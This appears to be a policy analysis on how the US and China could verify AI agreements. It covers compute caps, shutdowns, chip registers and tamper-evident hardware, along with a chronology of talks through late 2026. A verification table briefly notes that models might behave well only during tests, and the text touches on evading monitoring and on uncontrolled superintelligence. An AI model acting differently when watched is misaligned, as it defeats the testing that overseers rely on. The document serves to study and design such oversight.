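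Verifying data centre computations is not yet possible and depends on building two things. One is equipment that makes a tamper-evident record of what the chips did, using either existing confidential computing features or new network devices. The other is a neutral data centre, inspected and guarded by both sides, where software could check the full records without showing them to anyone. Either side might keep the right to wipe the neutral data centre's memory if it feared an attack.

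Harack and colleagues consider sending in human assessors to settle disputes that software cannot, with each assessor reporting a single yes-or-no judgement. Because people can't be made to forget what they have seen, an assessor who had read the most sensitive files might have to live in isolation for years. They think this extreme version would be unworkable in most cases. The possible need for it shows how much harder verification becomes once a treaty covers military work.

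The Oxford and MIRI studies therefore reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to be frightened enough to admit inspectors, who can make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues expect governments to guard their secrets, so verification has to rely more on technology than on access. Neither argument for optimism holds if states are both secretive and slow to invest.

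### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues begin by turning a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, a step that negotiators could easily skip. They then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

These approaches might verify the claim "model M passed the agreed test before release" in different ways. Under oversight, an auditor could watch the test and question the staff. Oversight of this kind can start soonest but reveals the most to outsiders. A proof could be a cryptographic record that M, and no other model, produced the results. It can keep the weights secret but covers only the exact statement proved. Infrastructure could mean a data centre whose equipment would not run any model without a test certificate. Such built-in controls could prevent a violation, but both states would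 have to trust the equipment.

There is interest in verification in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong favours tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, with cryptography to keep the weights and data secret.

### Five possible agreements

The difficulty of verification depends heavily on what the states promise. The table shows what the studies' findings and the technical results described earlier imply for five possible promises.

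| Agreement | What the verifier must observe | Access needed | Ready now | What would go unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident notification | Serious incidents, and whether the state reported them | Company reports and contact with staff | Government channels and some domestic reporting laws | Incidents that a company or government conceals |
| Safety tests before release | Which model took the test, its result, and which model went into use | Protected access to the weights, plus samples of later use | Testing by invited evaluators | Secret models, and models that behave well only in tests |
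| Cap on training compute | The size of every large run | Chip counts, logs and reruns, or taps | Chip registers and inspections | Runs on undeclared chips, or disguised as other work |
| Halt to large training runs | Whether any large run is taking place | As for a cap, but with less detail about permitted work | Inspections, and coarse readings of power use | Slow or scattered training, and hidden sites |
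| Ban on AI systems building their successors | What AI agents and researchers do each day | Research records, code and staff | Interviews and whistleblowers | Small experiments, and forbidden work that looks like ordinary coding |

Notification is the easiest promise to put into practice because it only requires sharing a report, but it is one of the hardest to verify completely, since proving that no incident went unreported would mean monitoring computations throughout the country. Harack and colleagues point out that states hide even disasters, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl. A government may also be unaware of an incident. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, so the US government could keep a promise to notify China and still have little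 to report.

Incidents with an outside victim are easier to check because the victim can also report them. That is one reason to review incidents jointly afterwards, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The proposal would bring technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists into standing groups and adapt existing military channels for incidents involving weapons.

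A testing agreement needs stronger evidence. The verifier must know that it has the real model, that neither side can steal the other's secrets, and that the test measures the danger. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, but they expect that a capable state could hack current versions of the technology. Fine-tuning takes very little compute, so a developer could also change the model after the test. The verifier would therefore have to keep checking that the tested version was the one in use.

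One of the sample rules in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would require approval before any deployment, including internal use, so it would also cover models that a company or army never released to the public. This would go well beyond current practice in China, where regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public services. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* quotes a China technology analyst as saying that the rules there give outside evaluators no continuing role during development. The United States, by contrast, is short of money for AI testing. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of its main federal AI testing agency at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's.

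Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include a cap on training in a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. To check a cap, a verifier has to both find training runs and measure them. Inspection after training gives the fullest evidence, but a site like Colossus 2 could finish a 10^26 run in under three days, well before even a weekly audit. Harack and colleagues describe an alternative in which the hardware stays locked until a neutral facility has approved the training plan. This looks nearly essential for the largest sites, though it would give whoever controlled the licences power over another country's research.

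A halt is simpler to verify in one respect. If the rule forbids runs of both 8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the verifier does not need to tell them apart, and any convincing sign of large-scale training is enough to show a violation. The verifier needs to examine permitted work only if it might conceal training, so it could avoid learning much about what a chatbot told its users.

The successor ban is the hardest to define, let alone check. AI systems already write code and run experiments, and the same agent might fix a website and then improve a training algorithm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would restrict dangerous research as well as training. By contrast, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If research crossed a threshold, governments would give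 companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. A verifier would then need to know how each company divides its compute between projects.

Access to that research would expose the methods a rival most wants. Baker and colleagues also note that AI used only inside a company may leave few outward signs. On present evidence, a successor ban could be only partly verified, perhaps by combining a training cap with interviews and rules on what the largest internal systems may do.

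### Why a shutdown is easier to check than permitted use

An inspector standing beside a computer can easily tell whether it is switched off, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that without special tools the inspector can learn essentially nothing about the computations the machine is running.

A forbidden run is easier to detect from power readings at a site that is supposed to be shut down than at one doing permitted work. A cluster of 30,000 H100s draws about 30 MW. If a state had promised to shut down a site the size of Colossus 2, an unexplained 30 MW would be obvious on a meter, and the heat might be visible from above. If the site were running a permitted chatbot service at 946 MW, the same 30 MW would be only 3% of the load, and the verifier would have to examine the computations to find the forbidden run.

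A shutdown also avoids arguments about whether a job counts as training, inference or research, because all three have to stop. Inspectors could count the chips, disconnect them, and install cameras and meters. They would need to keep monitoring the site, since an intact cluster can restart quickly, and they would still have to search for chips elsewhere.

The obvious disadvantage of switching off AI chips is losing everything useful they do. Harack and colleagues consider verified shutdown or destruction so costly that they leave it out of their main analysis. It might suit an emergency or a small share of each side's chips. Under a long agreement, states would probably want to keep their AI services, and most of the technical difficulty of verification comes from allowing that.

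### Training spread over many small sites

A state that expected inspectors at its largest data centres could link smaller ones. With the chips Nvidia is making in 2026, six sites of about 1,300 chips each would match the cluster of 30,000 H100s.

The links need not be extraordinary. Suppose the sites train a model with a trillion parameters and exchange a full set of 16-bit updates once an hour. Each exchange is 16 trillion bits, so it needs

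16 × 10^12 / 3,600 = 4.4 billion bits a second,

which commercial fibre can carry. Exchanging updates every ten seconds would take 360 times as much. The open question is how well the training works when sites go an hour without comparing results. Harack and colleagues assume it works well, and Scher and Thiergart think a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centres for this reason.

Scher and Thiergart's main reply is to track chips instead of buildings. The random check of 133 chips from a register of 1.74 million, described earlier, works equally well whether the 30,000 missing chips are in one warehouse or sixty. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register new chips as they leave the production line.

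They also propose limiting the connections between groups of declared chips. In their example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside. If such a group generates 5,000 tokens a second, its answers need 8 megabits a second at the 200 bytes a token assumed earlier for network taps, so a limit of 10 megabits a second would let the service continue. Sending one full set of updates for the trillion-parameter model would take more than 18 days at that limit. A developer who could compress the updates a hundredfold would need only about four and a half hours, so the limit would have to account for better compression. The limit would also be a nuisance for legitimate work that needs many connected chips.

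Spreading a project out involves more builders, technicians and suppliers, which should help whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think these programmes could still work if training moved to thousands of consumer devices, where methods based on specialised chips would fail.

The evidence from 2026 makes the objection more serious in some ways. If it held modern AI hardware, the median large American data centre could already host a 10^26 run on its own, so a state might not need to scatter its training. The chip register that would answer the objection also does not exist. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers have taken enough chips into China for 22 clusters of 30,000 H100s. Scattered training is most dangerous when a state also has a stock of unregistered chips like these.

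### Algorithms that need less compute

Better algorithms create a different problem. If they halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a model that once took 10^26 operations takes 1.25 × 10^25, and training it in 96 days requires 3,750 H100s instead of 30,000. If the halving takes six months, fewer than 500 chips are enough.

Nobody knows how fast training efficiency will improve for future models. In November 2026, METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which it does not attribute to compute, and this finding does not support assuming a slow rate. However, the finding concerns capability rather than training efficiency, so it cannot simply replace the halving time in the example.

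Negotiators could lower the threshold regularly, and random checks of declared chips would still work fairly well. For a 90% chance of noticing that 3,750 chips were missing from the same register of 1.74 million, inspectors would need to check about 1,070 instead of 133, which is still practical. Finding 3,750 chips that were never on the register would be much harder. The forbidden run would also be hard to detect with power sensors, because its power use would fall within their margin of error. Baker and colleagues therefore expect external devices to be most useful early in an agreement.

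States could instead try to slow the progress itself. Baker and colleagues mention limiting chip production and algorithm experiments that use a lot of compute, but consider these limits costly. They would also bring back the problem of inspecting research. A reply that holds up better is that verification only has to work long enough for society to develop better defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse. This works for dangers that society can learn to withstand, but is much less reassuring to people who think a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal, which is why MIRI's researchers want to restrict algorithmic research too.

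### How long it would take and what it might cost

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, to a standard that governments might accept. Wider and stronger coverage would take one to three years of intense work. They think engineers might design, build and install external devices in as little as several months.

Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about hardware. They think states could set up a chip register in under a year and begin physical inspections immediately, but that secure location features inside chips are at least two years away. One tamper-proof device that engineers could add to existing chips would need one to two years of development and another year for production and installation. They wrote this in 2024, and the network taps that both sides could trust still exist only as a design. These estimates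 therefore describe how long the work would take once it was funded, not when it will be ready.

The studies also disagree about whether verification could rely on current chips. Harack and colleagues hope that confidential computing in these chips could support a rapid start. Baker's team and the MIRI researchers doubt that the chips could resist a powerful state with physical access to them. The planned attacks on Lucid Computing's system should provide some evidence, though only on a small scale.

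Cankaya's target of 1% to 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware is a useful guide to the price of verification. A billion-dollar cluster of 30,000 H100s would need $10 million to $100 million. The world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would have cost about $580 billion at the H100's release price, which implies $6 billion to $58 billion for complete coverage. Newer chips provide more computing per dollar, so the true figure is probably lower, but this estimate excludes the cost of inspectors, neutral data centres and any slowdown of the chips.

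Colossus 2 would need about 440,000 sensors to monitor each processor separately, but only about 6,100 to monitor each rack of 72. Baker and colleagues think monitoring by rack could work if the states accepted larger errors, which would make a run easier to hide.

Research spending is tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of secure hardware devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a broader group. They would spend new money first on prototypes and pilots, then on having the best available experts attack the devices, and only then on mass production. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up the development of verification technology now, although they are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm.

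## What officials and negotiators say, and what the United States and China have agreed

The feasibility studies cover what states could verify if they wanted an agreement. The main evidence on whether Washington and Beijing want one is what officials, executives and scholars say in public. Such statements are a poor guide to what a government would finally accept, because the speaker may be bargaining or addressing voters, and positions can change quickly. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in May 2026 that the Trump administration had at first shown little interest in talks with China on AI, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed both governments.

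Statements by officials and negotiators are more useful as evidence of their reasons. Engineers may be able to answer an official who objects that monitoring would fail, but they cannot answer one who objects that the terms are unfair.

### The American argument over slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published two essays on the subject in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared frontier models to aeroplanes. He wanted outside testers to examine every model above a compute threshold, and the government to have the power to block any that posed unacceptable risks. He also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. He did not discuss how one state would verify another's compliance.

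By September, Amodei (2026) had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. The New Indian Express opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* sets out his three steps: evaluators would work inside every frontier laboratory, laboratories in democracies would agree on limits under an antitrust waiver, and the United States would then try to coordinate with China. The last step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. According to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what would happen if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

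One of his proposals is a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems, modelled on the Soviet-American missile limits of the 1970s. The New Indian Express article objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. The rate is hard to measure even from inside a company, as METR's wide range of estimates for the acceleration at Anthropic suggests. Two governments could hardly enforce a limit with measurements that imprecise. Inputs such as compute are easier to measure, although Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on them.

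Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that his September essay called for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on smuggling and distillation, and a lead for democracies "as large as possible". Anthropic already held this position. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. A longer lead would give the leader more time to pause alone, as Gan's model shows. But China has less reason to sign an agreement with people who openly want to keep it as far behind as possible.

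David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to run AI policy at the White House, replied within a day. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes his post. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, saying they set the pace at the frontier and could hold back dangerous models without a new law. If they insisted on regulation first, he would suspect them of trying to protect their competitive position. He added that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement". That prediction is about China's willingness to sign, which better monitoring would not necessarily change.

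Sacks's main argument has some theoretical support. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by the leading country alone reduced the risk of catastrophe almost as much as a mutual pause. But that pause covered every developer in the country, while Anthropic and OpenAI have strong American competitors. The heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division endorsed Amodei's essay within two days, so those competitors might join in. Any agreement among the companies would raise the antitrust problem for which Amodei wants a waiver.

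Other American critics reject binding limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks on crisis management and military AI, but warns that other countries would use enforceable limits on American companies to catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. Sacks, by contrast, thinks China would refuse to sign.

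### What Chinese officials and scholars object to

China's public response to the September essay was mostly about American motives. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives", according to The Insider, a Russian news site that summarised reporting by the Washington Post. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI industry and excluding China from global AI governance. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a journal of China's internet regulator that some countries use talk of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology.

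An article from Fudan University in Shanghai raises similar suspicions, examining the commercial interests and political considerations behind Amodei's June essay. Sacks, who has little else in common with these critics, also doubts that safety is Anthropic's only motive. A company can have a financial interest in a proposal and still be right about the risk, but these suspicions make Anthropic's proposals a difficult starting point for negotiations.

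Another Chinese concern is that greater transparency could compromise security. *MAD problem*, an article about the talks, reports that some people in China fear that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain the country's technological secrets. It also quotes Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an expert on nuclear negotiations, who says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side. The Chinese regulator's questions to Nvidia about the H20 are consistent with this distrust, and Beijing would probably distrust any American tool for tracking chips inside China. China might more readily accept equipment it could build or inspect itself, as in Cankaya's design.

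The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it distrusts partly because China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. After years of fruitless talks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement and the 1963 test ban within about nine months of that crisis. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

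Chinese views appear to be changing. Seth Center led the American delegation at the first government talks on AI, in 2024. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he says more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and China's leaders discuss them a little more openly. He thinks having several capable models has also made China more confident. But he warns that Beijing may see American anxiety as an opportunity to sell Chinese models around the world while the United States debates safety.

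The concerned researchers' influence is hard to judge. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that he had found a serious conversation about AI safety among China's elite, which some people in Washington had not known about. He accepted that it was fair to doubt whether the people in that conversation have any say in policy. The same doubt applies to American executives, whose calls for a slowdown President Trump has rejected.

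### Domestic rules as groundwork for an agreement

Some analysts want each country to build up its own oversight first. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that cooperation requires institutions on both sides that can evaluate models, define risk thresholds and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. Neither country fully has such institutions yet. At least eight Chinese government and military bodies have a stake in AI policy, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order began a classified evaluation process focused on cybersecurity, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. The separate White House Accord is also voluntary. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026) describes it as a 308-word text under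 which companies monitor their own progress.

In its roadmap, the Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years and does not expect it to produce a single arms control treaty. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington and Beijing use their dialogue in the meantime to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together.

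The case for this approach is strongest for agreements about testing, because a promise to test models achieves little if a country has no competent testers. It is weaker for a limit on compute, because the domestic laws described earlier do not provide for an independent search for undeclared training runs, and more laws of the same kind would not add one. A two-year delay could also be harmful if compute and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

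In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list from that day. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

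The petition shows that support for coordination extends to senior staff at several competing companies. It does not show how common that support is, because it does not count colleagues who disagreed or never saw it, and nearly half of the signatories on that date worked for one company. The signatories also ask for a capability that does not yet exist, so signing does not imply a belief that verification would work.

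### What arms control negotiators expect

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators about the prospects for an agreement. They published the results as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". In 2024 Gladstone had assessed catastrophic AI risk for the US government. Liron Shapira, who discussed the interviews with the brothers on his podcast *Doom Debates*, describes the interviewees as "the top arms control negotiators".

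Jeremie Harris rules out a treaty mainly because the Senate would have to ratify it. That takes two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can block a treaty if all 100 vote. He expects progress to come after an AI incident that kills many people. In his example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die, and Trump then meets Xi and insists that China stop, without waiting for a treaty.

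A deal between leaders can take effect quickly, but a later president can abandon it just as quickly. Ratification offers some protection, although the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty even though the Senate had approved it.

Harris also says that the United States lacks the verification technology to be confident that China had stopped. If he is right about how a deal would come about, negotiators would have to rely on whatever equipment was ready when the crisis came, which is a good reason to build and test it beforehand. The sudden halt in his scenario would at least be easier to verify than permitted use.

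The interviews are better evidence about how negotiations work than about the odds of an agreement. Experience with missiles and warheads may not carry over to AI, and the results depend on whom the interviewers chose. The brothers also had firm views. In *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*, an earlier interview with Faggella, they argued that trusting China on advanced AI was dangerous and that slowing its progress might be vital. The Senate's two-thirds rule is an obstacle regardless of how much weight the interviews deserve.

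### The talks from 2024 to December 2026

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. The two presidents still agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but neither side gained a way to check the other's compliance.

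AI returned to the agenda before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that American officials were exploring an emergency channel, but a Chinese spokesperson asked about talks had "no information available at this time". In its fact sheet on the summit, the White House announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

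On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed. He also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how this would work. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

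It accepted the general idea a few days later, during Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text is nearly identical but refers to "super intelligence". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, but Xinhua's list uses "AI". Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

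The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

A channel could be useful even without an agreement on limits. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a channel would not require the two sides to trust each other first, and that named contacts and agreed types of incident could help clarify intentions early in a crisis. But a channel works only if the other side answers, and in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A state could also stay silent about an incident.

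On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

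Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Verifying even the narrow version would be very difficult, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

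| | What the two governments did | Limit on AI | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peru, November 2024 | Agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control | One military use | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Discussed an AI dialogue | None | None |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Heard an American proposal for incident alerts | None | None |
| Washington, 23 to 25 September 2026 | Agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | None | None |
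| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Agreed on human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Military use | None announced |

These are political commitments rather than treaties, so either government could drop them without breaking a ratified agreement. None limits how large a model either country may train.

Trump gave little sign in Shenzhen that he wanted such a limit. He told other leaders that the United States opposed regulation that would stifle the technology, although he acknowledged it had some bad aspects, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expected tariffs to be the main unfinished business, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries' trade truce lasts until 10 January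 2027.

### Which objections better monitoring could answer

| Objection | Would working monitoring answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| China would cheat while American companies obeyed the law | Largely, if the United States responded to violations |
| Nobody can measure the speed of self-improvement | Yes, but no such measurement exists, and a compute limit would avoid the need for one |
| Inspections and safety data would expose China's secrets | Only if the method protected those secrets |
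| China is unlikely to join | Not by itself |
| A limit would keep China in second place | No |
| A limit would let other countries catch up | It could stop them from passing the limit, but not from reaching it |
| The Senate would not ratify a treaty | No, although stronger evidence might persuade some senators |

The first three objections are at least partly about monitoring, which the technical work addresses. Random checks of registered chips could make some kinds of cheating risky, and rerunning computations in an isolated room could protect secrets. Neither method is ready for use between rival states, so the critics are right about the present. Their case would be weaker if Lucid Computing's trial and others like it went well.

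The two objections about catching up conflict. By Epoch AI's customs estimate, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. A freeze on each country's total compute would preserve that ratio, an outcome Salib expects China to refuse. A limit on the size of any single training run would treat both countries alike, but Chinese developers, who have trailed by about seven months on average, could then catch up at the limit, which is what R Street objects to. A verifier could in principle check either rule, but better monitoring would not settle which one the two governments should choose.

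Salib argues that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling China's progress to secure a mutual deal. But China also has leverage. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Beijing could retaliate with controls on rare earths, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Offering more chips might not achieve much either. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they built up their own supply.
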